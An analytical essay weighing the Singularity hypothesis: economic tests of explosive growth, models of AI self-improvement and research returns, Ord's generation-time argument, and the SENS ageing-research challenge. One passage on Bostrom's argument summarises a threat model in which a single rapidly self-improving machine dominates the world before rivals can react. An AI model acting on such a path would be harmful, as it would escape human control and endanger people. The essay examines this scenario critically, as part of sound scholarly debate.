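The projected date is much weaker. Nordhaus himself called the projection of capital's share a primitive exercise. He extended a straight line to forecast a process that, in his own model, speeds up. He also warned that housing and measurement errors may explain much of the rise in capital's share, which would make even the positive result doubtful. Nor could anyone have used his data to foresee a sudden intelligence explosion. If a laboratory's software began improving itself rapidly next year, the national accounts up to this year would look ordinary. The tests can detect a gradual economic transformation, which is reasonable to look for but is not what Good or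 Yudkowsky predicted.

### What if AI could do all the work?

In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, researchers at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, asked what would happen if AI could replace human labour across most or all of the economy. They define explosive growth as more than 30 percent a year, about ten times the usual rate.

Their first argument is that such an economy could invest in every input it needs, including workers. Let β measure how much output rises with the stock of machines and AI workers, and let r measure how much research raises productivity, allowing for the fact that ideas get harder to find. Growth becomes hyperbolic if

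r + β > 1.

One estimate of r for the American economy is about 0.32, so β only has to exceed 0.68 for the condition to hold. If doubling all the machines and AI workers doubles output, β is 1, well above that threshold. But the estimate of r comes from an economy where people do the research.

Their second argument doesn't need technological progress. They calculate that growth will exceed 30 percent a year if an AI worker costs no more than

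s^(10/7) × $150,000,

where s is the fraction of output that people save. They assume that the brain performs about 10¹⁵ operations a second and that an AI worker would need the same. At the hardware prices they used, this costs about $15,000, and the condition holds if people save 20 percent of output, which many countries have done.

The result depends heavily on how many operations the brain is assumed to perform. With 10¹⁶ operations, an AI worker costs $150,000 and people would have to save everything they produce. Nordhaus used 10¹⁸, which raises the cost to $15 million and makes the condition impossible to meet until hardware is at least a hundred times cheaper. Falling prices could eventually close that gap, so the argument is better evidence that explosive growth is possible than of when it would begin.

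Erdil and Besiroglu's third argument is that rapid automation could produce a large, perhaps temporary, jump in output. They weigh their arguments against nine objections, including regulation, shortages of land and energy, and people's preference for goods and services from other people. They find that many critics never calculate how much a bottleneck would slow growth. Land is scarce, for example, but growth could still be very fast for decades before land became the limit. They judge several of the objections credible but none decisive, and put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

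This doesn't contradict Nordhaus, who asked whether the economy was already on the way to a Singularity. They examined how the economy would change if AI could replace workers. An economy without such AI could fail all six of his tests and still grow explosively after someone invented it.

### The tests in 2026

*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) disputes Nordhaus's condition itself. In its model, capital and labour can complement each other at any given moment, which would fail his first test. But firms gather data as they produce and use it to automate more tasks, so capital gradually takes over people's work, and output can become infinite at a finite date. If the model is right, economists can't tell from today's elasticity whether growth could explode, because automation changes how easily capital replaces labour. The model shows that this could happen, but not that firms are accumulating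 data and capital fast enough.

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) raises the related doubt that the elasticity may not be a stable feature of the economy. It also repeats the warning that much of the measured rise in capital's share may come from housing and higher company mark-ups. Both points make Nordhaus's tests less informative, whatever their results.

In June 2026 the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) launched a set of AI indicators, part of which, *Tracking the economic singularity*, reruns three of Nordhaus's tests: productivity growth, capital's share of income and information's share of capital. The lab dropped the elasticity and the hidden productivity gains because both are hard to measure regularly. It dropped the ratio of capital to output because it is unclear which way the ratio should move. If machines become ever more productive, each unit of capital yields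 more output and the ratio falls. Nordhaus's own equation, Y = c·A·K, implies the same, since K/Y falls as A rises. Even if capital is adjusted for its quality, the ratio settles at a constant rather than accelerating. So at least one of Nordhaus's three negative results is doubtful.

The lab added others, such as interest rates and electricity generation, to make 12 indicators. On 1 July 2026 it rated two as strong evidence of a transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and saw "no decisive evidence" overall. The two strong ones were capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, which are closely related to the two tests that Nordhaus had found positive. The lab compares each indicator with what would be likely if it had stayed at its 2010 level, so an indicator that keeps rising steadily can be rated strong even if it isn't accelerating. Output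 and productivity, where an explosion would have to appear, were both neutral. Output growth was around its historical average, which also doesn't support Modis's prediction that American growth would slow progressively from 2013.

Economists disagree about whether productivity has begun to respond to AI. In February, Erik Brynjolfsson, who directs the Stanford lab, argued in Fortune (2026) that a productivity revival was under way. An economist at Capital Economics pointed out that output in information and communication industries had risen while employment there fell. But five months later, Brynjolfsson's own lab reported no break in labour productivity growth. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* suggests why an effect would have been hard to see at first. By mid-2025, only 5.7 percent of American working hours involved generative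 AI. Even if it had made those hours 50 percent more productive, the result would have been a one-time rise in total output of less than 3 percent. Those hours have probably increased since, so the figure is a poor guide to the years ahead.

In a passage of his 2024 book quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, Kurzweil concedes that productivity growth "as traditionally measured" has slowed since the internet revolution of the 1990s, and calls the slowdown one of the great economic mysteries of the past decade. Nordhaus had earlier looked for hidden gains in the industries that use information technology and had not found them on any broad scale, which counts against mismeasurement, the easiest explanation for Kurzweil.

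## Do the newest objections to rapid self-improvement survive the replies?

Economic statistics come from economies in which people did nearly all the research, so they can't show whether a machine that redesigns itself would keep improving. Thorstad addressed this question in "Against the singularity hypothesis", published in *Philosophical Studies* in May 2024. Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, a philosopher at Rutgers University, and Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, replied in 2025 with "Rebooting the Singularity". The dispute is mainly about how fast research gets harder as it succeeds, and whether machines could add research labour fast enough to compensate.

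### What Thorstad grants and what he doubts

Most of the sceptics who answered Chalmers in 2012 doubted that machines would reach the human level, and some doubted that intelligence is a single thing. Thorstad accepts both assumptions for the sake of argument. He also sets aside the economic claims that Nordhaus tested, which he considers highly contentious but worth taking seriously. He disputes only the claim that machine intelligence will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He concludes that supporters owe strong evidence for this claim and haven't yet produced enough, though he doesn't claim that such growth is physically impossible.

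Thorstad gives five reasons for doubt. The most general is that implausible claims need strong evidence. Supporters can accept this rule, but it settles little, because someone who expects research to speed up when there are many more researchers won't find rapid self-improvement so implausible. His other four reasons are more useful because each identifies something that could slow the growth.

One objection is that good ideas become harder to find. Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Between 1971 and 1991, developed countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60 percent while the growth of crop yields fell by 15 percent, so each dollar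 produced only about half as much growth. Between 1971 and 2014, research productivity in semiconductors fell eighteen-fold, and chip capacity kept doubling about every two years only because companies put more and more labour and capital into research.

Stricter safety rules may explain part of the fall in drug approvals, but the semiconductor figure is harder to dismiss. One cause of the problem is the large amount of knowledge researchers must handle, and Thorstad concedes that machines would be better at this than people. He argues that the problem would still affect machines, because the supply of easy discoveries depends on the subject, not on who is studying it.

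Bottlenecks are another reason to doubt rapid self-improvement. If a research process has ten equally long parts and machines make nine of them instantaneous, the tenth still takes as long as before, so the whole process is only ten times faster. This arithmetic is correct, and it undermines Bostrom's idea of a takeoff within days. But a tenfold speed-up would still compress a decade of AI progress into a year, which would alarm most people, and researchers could then work on speeding up the tenth part.

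Thorstad also points to physical limits. The transistors in the best chips are only about ten times as wide as a typical atom, packing them more densely risks overheating, and a new chip factory costs billions of dollars. These are good reasons to expect a limit to the current kind of hardware, but they don't show how close AI software is to its own limit.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it. The best chip had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, about 33 million times as many, but few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance.

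Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, weakens this argument in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) by pointing out that Elo ratings, the usual measure of strength at chess and Go, are logarithmic. A lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, so a program that gains 400 points every decade improves its odds against a fixed opponent tenfold every decade. The same progress is linear in Elo and exponential in odds. Scores capped at 100 percent have a different problem, because they cannot grow exponentially for long.

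Thorstad had invited supporters to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and wrote in 2024 that nobody had offered a plausible one. One candidate now is the "time horizon" that the research group METR estimates for AI systems. It is the length of task a system can complete, measured by the time a person would need. Ord reports that time horizons have grown exponentially in recent years, perhaps faster. But he adds that even an infinite time horizon would mean only perfect reliability on the kinds of computer task in the test. Such a system might still be poor at learning on the job or at original thinking. So the measure grows exponentially, as Thorstad asked, but it does not meet his other requirement, that a machine a thousand times better on it would have the powers supporters attribute to superintelligence.

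### His case against Chalmers and Bostrom

Thorstad then argues that the two leading philosophical defences of the hypothesis don't overcome these doubts. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Turing. Thorstad replies that this is one observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. Critics can agree that returns were high then and still expect them to fall. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than Turing but could not have designed a computer. Both objections are sound, but they only remove Chalmers's evidence for the thesis and don't show that the thesis is false.

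The second defence comes from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom calls the design effort that goes into a machine "optimization power", and the effort needed for each further unit of improvement "recalcitrance". Intelligence then grows at the rate

optimization power / recalcitrance.

To get growth that reaches infinity, Bostrom assumes that recalcitrance falls as intelligence I rises, so that it equals 1/I. Suppose that people contribute a constant effort of 1 and the machine contributes an effort equal to its own intelligence, which also starts at 1. Then

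dI/dt = k · (1 + I) · I.

If people worked alone, the equation would be dI/dt = k · I, with k set so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. Adding the machine's help makes intelligence infinite at 18 months, which is the result Thorstad cites.

Bostrom justifies falling recalcitrance by supposing that computers had been doubling in capacity every 18 months under roughly constant effort, in line with Moore's law and better software. Thorstad objects that effort had to rise eighteen-fold to sustain the doubling, and that capacity is not the same as intelligence. He concludes that recalcitrance has been rising, in which case Bostrom's model wouldn't even produce exponential growth.

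Bostrom had other reasons to expect low recalcitrance, which Thorstad finds either modest or empty. One is that an AI could improve by reading the whole Library of Congress. Thorstad accepts this but points out that humanity already has that library and has not become superintelligent. Another is that a single clever insight into software might be enough. Thorstad replies that this only restates what supporters hope for.

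### The growth equation both sides can use

Thorstad notes that many arguments for the hypothesis already allow for research getting harder. The usual model comes from the economist Charles Jones, and Ord explains how researchers have adapted it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of AI software, meaning how much useful work it gets from a given amount of computing power, and let L be the amount of research labour. Then

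dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β).

The constant δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for researchers duplicating one another's work. If λ is 0.5, four times as many researchers make progress only twice as fast. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, the same researchers achieve only half the percentage growth they did before once software is four times as efficient.

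Now suppose that AI can do all the research. The amount of labour is then the computing power C multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so L = C · A. If C stays fixed, putting this into the equation gives

dA/dt = k · A^r, where r = 1 + λ − β.

This is the same equation that Sandberg discussed for the growth of knowledge, but now r has an explanation. It exceeds 1 whenever λ is larger than β, meaning that the extra labour from better software more than makes up for ideas getting harder to find. The table shows how much this condition matters. In every row, A starts at 1 and k is 1 per year, so efficiency initially grows at the same rate.

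| λ | β | r | Years to 10 times | Years to 1,000 times | Years to a million times | Infinite at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 3.7 | 4.7 | year 5 |
| 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.5 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | year 2 |

Ideas get harder to find in all four rows, including the two that reach infinity. So Thorstad's evidence that research productivity falls is not enough. He needs to show that it falls fast enough to make β at least as large as λ.

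His own semiconductor figure doesn't support this. Chip capacity doubled every two years from 1971 to 2014, growing about three-million-fold over 21.5 doublings, while research effort rose eighteen-fold. For growth to stay steady in Jones's equation, L^λ has to rise as fast as A^β. That means 18^λ equals 3,000,000^β, so β is about 0.19λ. If computing capacity had supplied the research labour, r would have been 1 + 0.81λ, which is above 1 for any positive λ.

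The same calculation affects Thorstad's criticism of Bostrom. Recalcitrance is the effort needed for one more unit of improvement, not for one more doubling. In 2014 the industry was adding about three million times as much capacity each year as in 1971, with eighteen times the effort, so the effort per unit had fallen by a factor of more than 160,000. Thorstad is right that it fell more slowly than Bostrom assumed, but for hardware it fell by enough for hyperbolic growth. Thorstad also rightly warns that even a small decline in research productivity becomes very large when it compounds over many cycles, but the labour supplied by machines compounds over the same cycles.

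Thorstad still has two good answers. First, the calculation assumes that chip research needed only labour, when it also needed factories, equipment and capital, so bottlenecks and physical limits could still stop the process. Second, as Ord himself points out, the calculation is about the quantity of labour, not intelligence. He writes that a model in which A stands for efficiency describes an "efficiency explosion" or a "labour explosion", and that nobody using it has yet modelled an intelligence explosion. A billion copies of an average researcher would do a great deal of research and might well design something cleverer than themselves, but the equation doesn't imply that they would.

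### Rebooting the Singularity

In June 2025, Kirk-Giannini (2025) asked philosophers and AI researchers online for recent, quotable expressions of scepticism about the hypothesis, preferably from well-known people. On 16 July he announced the finished draft of a paper, written with Davidson and intended for an academic journal. About half of the paper is philosophical and half is empirical.

In the philosophical half of their reply, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson define the hypothesis in general as the claim that there will be a period of rapid technological progress once AI systems can contribute to AI research. Thorstad attacks a strong version, in which growth keeps accelerating over many orders of magnitude. Kirk-Giannini and Davidson argue that a weak version is nearly as worrying for AI safety, has much better arguments in its favour, and is less exposed to the objections.

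The growth equation helps explain why this is plausible. In the table above, changing r from 1.5 to 0.5 makes the first tenfold improvement take about three times as long, but a thousandfold improvement more than thirty times as long. A forecast of a short burst of progress therefore depends much less on how quickly research gets harder and more on k, which is how fast the machines can work when they first take over. Thorstad himself says that diminishing research productivity may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge".

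However, supporters who defend only the weak version are close to saying that AI will make AI research much faster for a while, which many people who reject the Singularity could accept. That version is also far from the superintelligence that Chalmers described. An abstract for a talk called *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly calls the most extreme takeoff scenarios "highly improbable", but describes it as credible that self-improvement could quickly change what AI systems can do in ways that matter for safety.

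Whether the weak version is nearly as worrying depends on how it is supposed to lead to catastrophe. In Bostrom's argument, one machine becomes so capable so quickly that it can dominate the world before anyone else catches up. Thorstad points out that a slower rise gives rivals time to compete and people time to react. A less powerful machine may also be unable to destroy humanity. Even the deliberate use of every existing nuclear weapon, he notes, would probably fall short of that. These are real gaps in the argument, and a tenfold improvement in software efficiency doesn't fill them by itself. Thorstad also argues that distant dangers can be left to later, better-informed generations, but that argument is weak if a burst of progress might begin soon.

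### The estimates and the errors in them

In the empirical half of their paper, Kirk-Giannini and Davidson use published estimates of returns to research and their own mathematical model to argue that strong growth in machine learning is plausible. Such estimates usually give the ratio λ/β, the number of times output doubles when research effort doubles. Researchers often call this ratio r as well. The condition for explosive growth is the same as before, because λ/β exceeds 1 whenever λ exceeds β.

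When Kirk-Giannini asked for comments, a reader checked the draft's numbers against one of its sources, a 2024 study by Ege Erdil and colleagues. The draft gave the return for linear programming, a standard method for planning problems, as 1.51, but the reader found a central estimate of 1.077 in the source. The draft also gave a 90 percent confidence interval of 0.082 to 2.42, when the lower end should have been 0.82.

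Kirk-Giannini accepted that the draft had two errors: the misplaced decimal point and a figure of 1.58 taken from the study's more complicated model. He had meant to use the study's simpler estimate of 1.66, because he was a little suspicious of the complicated model. He didn't mention 1.51 or 1.077 in that explanation, so it is unclear which number he would now give for linear programming.

With β and the starting growth rate unchanged, a ratio of 1.077 puts the date of infinite growth more than six times further away than a ratio of 1.51. A ratio that close to 1 could also easily turn out to be below 1. Correcting the confidence interval slightly strengthens the case for accelerating growth, but its lower end, 0.82, is still below 1, so the data are compatible with a process that slows down. The estimates show that Thorstad can't simply assume that returns are too low, but they don't establish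 that returns are high enough.

The same reader also questioned the draft's assumption that doubling computing power doubles the number of useful researchers. The reader objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, while copies of one AI are identical, and that AI systems need exponentially more computing power to get steady gains in accuracy. Kirk-Giannini answered that copies would work on many tasks in parallel instead of trying to do one task more accurately. He argued that hiring more people means taking weaker and weaker candidates, but a laboratory that could duplicate a talented researcher, whom he called Ava, would never have to lower its standards. The reader agreed that a few copies would help roughly in proportion to their number, but thought that a company staffed entirely by Avas would share all her blind spots.

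This disagreement could determine whether an explosion happens. If the number of effective researchers grows only as a power γ of the work that the software can do, the exponent r becomes 1 + γλ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, r is 1.2 if γ is 1 but only 0.9 if γ is 0.5. In the second case, doubling the number of copies would be equivalent to having only about 1.4 times as many researchers, and the explosion would disappear. Nobody has measured γ for a research laboratory staffed entirely by machines, because there hasn't been one. Kirk-Giannini may be right that Ava's copies could retrain and develop different interests, but that is a guess about systems that don't exist yet.

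Thorstad has also restated his case on a podcast. According to the show notes for Into AI Safety's *Against 'The Singularity' w/ Dr. David Thorstad*, he explains how singularity arguments work and urges listeners to concentrate on present problems such as poverty, disease and authoritarian government. This view about priorities doesn't change the estimates of λ and β. Davidson has accepted one of the bottlenecks. According to the title of a September 2026 article listed on Forethought's *Tom Davidson* page, data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion "but they will slow it down".

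### Must an explosion reach infinity?

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, changes the terms of the argument. In the equation dA/dt = k · A^r, every case of faster-than-exponential growth becomes infinite at a finite date. Mathematicians say that such a curve has a vertical asymptote. Ord shows that this is a peculiarity of the equation. Consider instead

dA/dt = A · log A.

If A starts at 2, it reaches about 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two, and 1.1 million after three. It eventually outgrows any exponential but remains finite at every point in time. Such an equation could apply if each researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of researchers grew. Ord later found that Kurzweil had preferred the same form in 2003, because he could not see how a finite world could contain infinite knowledge.

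On its own, the new kind of growth would matter little, because it occupies only a narrow gap between exponential growth and growth that reaches infinity. Ord's more important argument is that self-improvement happens in steps. Before a successor can start work, an AI system has to design it and someone or something has to train it. Ord calls the time this takes the "generation time".

Suppose each generation raises the current level, A, by A squared. In a continuous model that starts at 1, A would be infinite at time 1. With steps of one year each, A goes from 1 to 2, then 6, 42, 1,806 and, after five years, 3,263,442. The next step takes it past ten trillion. But if each step takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of steps can happen before any given date, so A stays finite however large the steps are.

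For A to become infinite by a finite date, the generation time has to shrink towards zero fast enough that infinitely many generations fit into a finite period. Generations of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 years and so on would do this, because they add up to two years. Even if A gains just one unit per generation, it passes every limit within those two years. But if the generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 years and so on, their total grows without limit, and A never becomes infinite by a finite date, even if every generation multiplies it enormously. Solomonoff's sum of 2 + 1 + 1/2 + … years did reach an infinity because each generation of his machines took half as long as the one before.

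Ord thinks it very unlikely that real generation times could approach zero. Designing better chip-making equipment can take decades, and improving the main training run takes months. Some loops take seconds, such as when an AI rewrites the software that gives it tools and instructions, but he expects these to run out of improvements quickly if the underlying model stays the same. He therefore expects growth to accelerate while machines shorten the loop, continue at a fast exponential rate once the loop can't get any shorter, and finally plateau.

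A minimum generation time doesn't guarantee a slow transition, because the resulting exponential growth could still be fast. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the first generation takes 12 months, the next three take 6, 3 and 1.5 months, and each one after that takes one month. If every generation doubles A, then A grows sixteenfold in the first 22.5 months and about 4,000-fold in each year after that.

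Ord's result helps Thorstad against Bostrom's equation, which contains an infinity and omits generation time. But it also deprives him of an easy argument. Thorstad describes hyperbolic growth as the most common model of an intelligence explosion and stresses how strong an assumption it is. If growth can outrun every exponential without being hyperbolic, he can't rule out an intelligence explosion just by refuting hyperbolic growth.

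Physical experiments are one likely limit on how short the loop could get. Luuk built a simulation in which an agent searches for discoveries by testing hypotheses. Greater intelligence helps the agent choose which hypothesis to test but doesn't make the test quicker. An agent that picks the best hypothesis 90 percent of the time, and otherwise chooses at random, can be at most nine times as fast as one that picks it 10 percent of the time. In the simulations it was between 1.8 and 8.9 times as fast.

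The limit of nine follows from the choice of 90 and 10 percent, so it is not an estimate of how much faster a real superintelligence would be. The result about delay is more informative. Even an agent that always chose correctly needed 902 units of time when tests were slow, as in physical experiments, but only 9.4 when they were fast, as in purely digital work. Luuk acknowledges that the argument is weakest for digital work. Although training a large model can take months, AI research is mostly digital, so Luuk's objection is much weaker against the software loop that Davidson and Ord discuss.

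### What the recent evidence touches

Mohamed El Louadi of the University of Tunis argues in *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) that the hypothesis has failed its empirical test. He writes that sixty years after Good's article there have been "exactly zero instances" of what Good described. He reports that experiments in self-improvement have given modest gains for a cycle or two and then levelled off, and that people rather than machines thought of every major new design of 2023 to 2025.

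The levelling off is weak evidence against Good's argument, because both sides would predict it. Good's explosion begins with a machine that is better than people at designing machines, and no experiment before 2026 started with one. Ord, who takes an explosion seriously, expects a loop that changes only one part of a system to stall. The observation that people supplied all the major ideas is more relevant, because it bears on the assumption that AI can replace research labour. Davidson's model needs that assumption for its exponent r to be meaningful, and Chalmers needs it to argue that human-level AI would lead to better AI.

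El Louadi also argues that returns are diminishing. Annual spending on research and development rose from $52 billion in 2020 to a projected $250 billion in 2025, while the yearly gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test scored out of 100, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. But gains have to shrink as scores approach the maximum. A system that goes from 44 to 60.1 eliminates 29 percent of its errors, and one that goes from 88 to 91.6 eliminates 30 percent, so progress has not slowed by that measure. The rise in spending is better evidence that research is getting harder, but it only shows β is above zero, which supporters already accept.

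By the autumn of 2026 the claim that machines contribute nothing important of their own was harder to defend. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Sergiu Klainerman (2026) is sceptical of self-improvement but describes several partial examples of it. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, proposes and tests changes to algorithms, including some used to train the language model it runs on. The Darwin Gödel Machine rewrites its own programming software, and some of the changes make it better at finding further changes. In September 2026 OpenAI announced an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. As many as 10,000 agents reportedly worked together on the solution.

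Klainerman, a mathematician, doesn't think such results amount to self-sustaining improvement. He compares this to attempts to create life in a laboratory, where chemists have made many of the components separately but can't get them to sustain one another. He also argues that machines optimize for objectives people give them, such as predicting the next word or writing faster code, and that nobody could have written down an objective for discovering calculus or quantum mechanics. He expects the major new ideas in AI to keep coming from people for the foreseeable future.

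The comparison with life is suggestive but doesn't establish much, since engineers designed AI systems from the start and can change any part of them. The argument about objectives is better. It counts against the step from efficiency to intelligence in general, though not against a labour explosion, because software efficiency is easy to measure and machines can work to improve it. Ord similarly worries that much recent progress came from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and that performance may level off where no such check exists. Mathematical proofs are among the easiest results to check, so even a solution to Navier–Stokes wouldn't show that machines can do every kind of research an intelligence explosion would require.

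Researchers in the field could help fill this gap, but few studies had examined their views systematically. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) cites two recent interview studies as predecessors, one with eight researchers and the other with five. The subject has at least reached the main scientific journals. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a *Science* article about the next intelligence explosion and a *Nature* article about automating AI research, both published after Thorstad wrote.

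More data on past progress may not settle the dispute. Ord proves that returns over a limited period can't show whether growth will reach infinity, because that depends on what happens later. If some measure grew by 10 percent one month, 20 percent the next and 30 percent the month after, its growth would be accelerating, but continuing the pattern would never make it infinite. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) treats the date of the explosion as random and examines how soon an observer could distinguish acceleration from steady exponential growth, which can't be worked out from the ordinary equation. Ord suggests that AI companies could be required to report their generation times, especially for the main stages of training. If those times stopped falling while machines did more of the work, that would be good evidence that Thorstad's bottlenecks were real.

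## Have scientists examined the transhumanist promises attached to it?

Supporters of the Singularity often also promised that people would be able to stop ageing, build machines out of individual molecules and copy their minds into computers. Specialists have examined these promises, and in one case a panel of judges ruled on whether the critics had succeeded. Many critics of the Singularity had them in mind when they dismissed it, but the dispute over research productivity doesn't depend on those promises.

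### Why nobody would criticise SENS in public

Aubrey de Grey, a computer scientist by training who worked in the genetics department at Cambridge, wanted to treat ageing as an engineering problem. His plan, Strategies for Engineered Negligible Senescence (SENS), sorts the damage that builds up in an ageing body into seven kinds and proposes a repair for each. The first treatments would only have to keep people alive until better ones arrived. De Grey's *Is SENS a farrago?* (2006) suggests that this could give many people alive today "four-digit lifespans".

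In 2005 a profile of de Grey became the most widely read story in *Technology Review*, a magazine affiliated with MIT. The magazine's editor, Jason Pontin, promised readers he would find a working biogerontologist (a biologist who studies ageing) to challenge de Grey's ideas. In an announcement quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, Pontin admitted that several biologists had criticised SENS to him privately but none would do so publicly. Cynthia Kenyon, well known for her work on ageing in worms, had agreed to review SENS but withdrew within days of Pontin announcing it, according to Fight Aging!'s *Cynthia Kenyon Backs Out*.

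Pontin thought biologists might consider SENS too silly to spend time on, or might be rejecting it without looking at the details. People have explained the silence about the Singularity in the same two ways, but Pontin offered money to find out which explanation was right for SENS.

### The prize and the 28 biologists

In July 2005 *Technology Review* announced a $20,000 prize. The magazine pledged half, and the other half came from the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had helped to create. Any molecular biologist working on ageing could enter. To win, an entrant had to submit an intellectually serious argument that SENS was "so wrong that it is unworthy of learned debate" and convince independent referees.

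This is a strange standard. A biologist could show that SENS would almost certainly fail and still lose, because people often debate unlikely ideas. Anyone who wrote a careful, referenced paper against SENS would also be giving it some of the learned debate it supposedly didn't deserve. One reader of the Fight Aging! post predicted that no sensible expert would touch the offer "with a ten foot pole".

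That November, Huber Warner and 27 other biogerontologists published a statement against SENS in *EMBO Reports*. They accused de Grey of presenting proposals that lacked scientific evidence as scientific ideas. They also pointed out that nobody had shown that any SENS treatment lengthened the life of any organism.

De Grey (2005) replied in the same issue with *Like it or not, life-extension research extends beyond biogerontology*. He wrote that Henry Ford had never warned customers that the parts of a car, taken separately, stay where they are when someone pours burning petrol on them. The comparison is fair to the extent that a set of repairs might work only in combination, but de Grey had no long-lived mouse to show that his repairs worked, whereas Ford had a working car.

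De Grey also complained that the critics hadn't done the reading. They cited two of his articles, but he thought they had taken their whole account of SENS from one table. For example, they mentioned the side effects of deleting the genes for telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds the ends of chromosomes, as if he had ignored them, and he pointed to a 2004 paper where he and several colleagues had discussed them. If he was right, the biologists had described parts of the plan carelessly. On their main point, the lack of evidence, he referred to the experimental work cited in his publications and mentioned a compound that had reversed some aspects of ageing and led to clinical trials. But he did not dispute that no single SENS treatment had yet lengthened a life.

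### What the challengers argued

Five entries came in, and three met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the challengers answered the rebuttals.

In an entry extracted in *is SENS the strategy of treating symptoms rather than causes of disease?* (crabsallover, 2010), Charles Mobbs objected that SENS treats the symptoms of ageing but not its causes. De Grey considered this an advantage because he thought repairing damage would be easier than slowing the processes that produce it. Bret Weinstein, then a doctoral student, submitted the second entry.

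The third, *Life Extension Pseudoscience and the SENS Plan*, had nine authors, most of them at universities or research institutes. In it, Estep, Kaeberlein and colleagues cite de Grey's papers and quote his timetable. Their best argument is about cancer. Most tumours need telomerase, an enzyme that lengthens chromosome ends, to keep growing, so de Grey proposed removing the genes responsible for this lengthening from a large fraction of the body's cells. Estep and colleagues objected that this would require several separate deletions in each of several trillion cells, and that the best methods fell short by many orders of magnitude. Even a method that worked in 99.9999 percent of five trillion cells would miss five million of them.

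They added that the plan might do harm even if it succeeded. Other researchers had bred mice that lacked a working part of telomerase. Once the ends of their chromosomes had shrunk to human length, these mice got more cancers of certain types and died younger. This is serious criticism because it gives a specific reason, based on published experiments, to doubt a specific part of the plan.

Much of the rest of the entry is weaker. Estep and colleagues listed 20 features of life-extension pseudoscience and argued that SENS had most of them. Several of these features describe the proposer's conduct, such as boasting or using the popular press to get around experts. They also wrote that any claim of a cure for ageing "must be pseudoscience" until somebody has evidence that a treatment works or a well-supported model of how ageing happens. Under that rule, SENS counts as pseudoscience without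 any examination of its proposals.

### The verdict

The five judges were Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's computer science and AI laboratory; Anita Goel, founder of a nanotechnology company; Vikram Kumar, a pathologist; Nathan Myhrvold, Microsoft's former chief technology officer; and Craig Venter, known for sequencing the human genome. In July 2006 they decided that nobody had won. MIT Technology Review's *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* reports that they unanimously found the entry by Estep's group the most eloquent, but did not think it had disproved SENS.

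Myhrvold, writing for the panel, put SENS in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas". He would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, but he thought the challengers had been "too quick to engage in name-calling". Brooks wrote of the challengers that he had "no confidence that they understand engineering". Venter thought the challengers hadn't shown SENS to be unworthy of discussion and that its supporters hadn't made a compelling case for it.

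Estep (2006), in *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, rejected the verdict on behalf of the group. None of the judges was an expert on ageing, and their summary didn't mention the group's main evidence. For example, de Grey had written that a study of mice suggested that changes in how the body switches genes on and off slow down with age. Estep replied that the figures showed the changes levelling off only in mutant mice, while in normal mice they kept increasing at every age measured. The judges should have commented on this dispute, which anyone can check by looking at the graphs, but they discussed whether "pseudoscience" was a fair word instead.

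*Technology Review* still paid the group its half of the prize, $10,000, which they donated to ageing research. David Gobel, a director of the Methuselah Foundation, called this "a perversion of the competition" in Live Science's *One Quest for Immortality Not Quite Science, Experts Say*. He was otherwise happy with the outcome, because the foundation had wanted scientists to go on the record instead of deriding SENS "behind closed doors".

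Within a year of Pontin's complaint, more than thirty researchers had signed criticism of SENS. Warner then wrote a longer critique. In *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try*, de Grey (2006) praised it for bringing the debate to "a proper level of measured discourse", though he thought its conclusion rested on errors. So at least one supporter accepted that he had a serious critic. Pontin's two explanations were hard to separate, because the biologists evidently thought SENS was silly and, if de Grey was right, had also missed parts of it.

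### What happened to the timetable

De Grey said that all parts of SENS should be working in mice within ten years, and perhaps in people ten years after that. The first deadline passed around 2016. In *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025), García-Barranquero and Pérez-González still report the objection that no experimental evidence shows SENS is feasible in complex organisms. They find that its supporters tend to blame a lack of funding when there is little evidence for a treatment.

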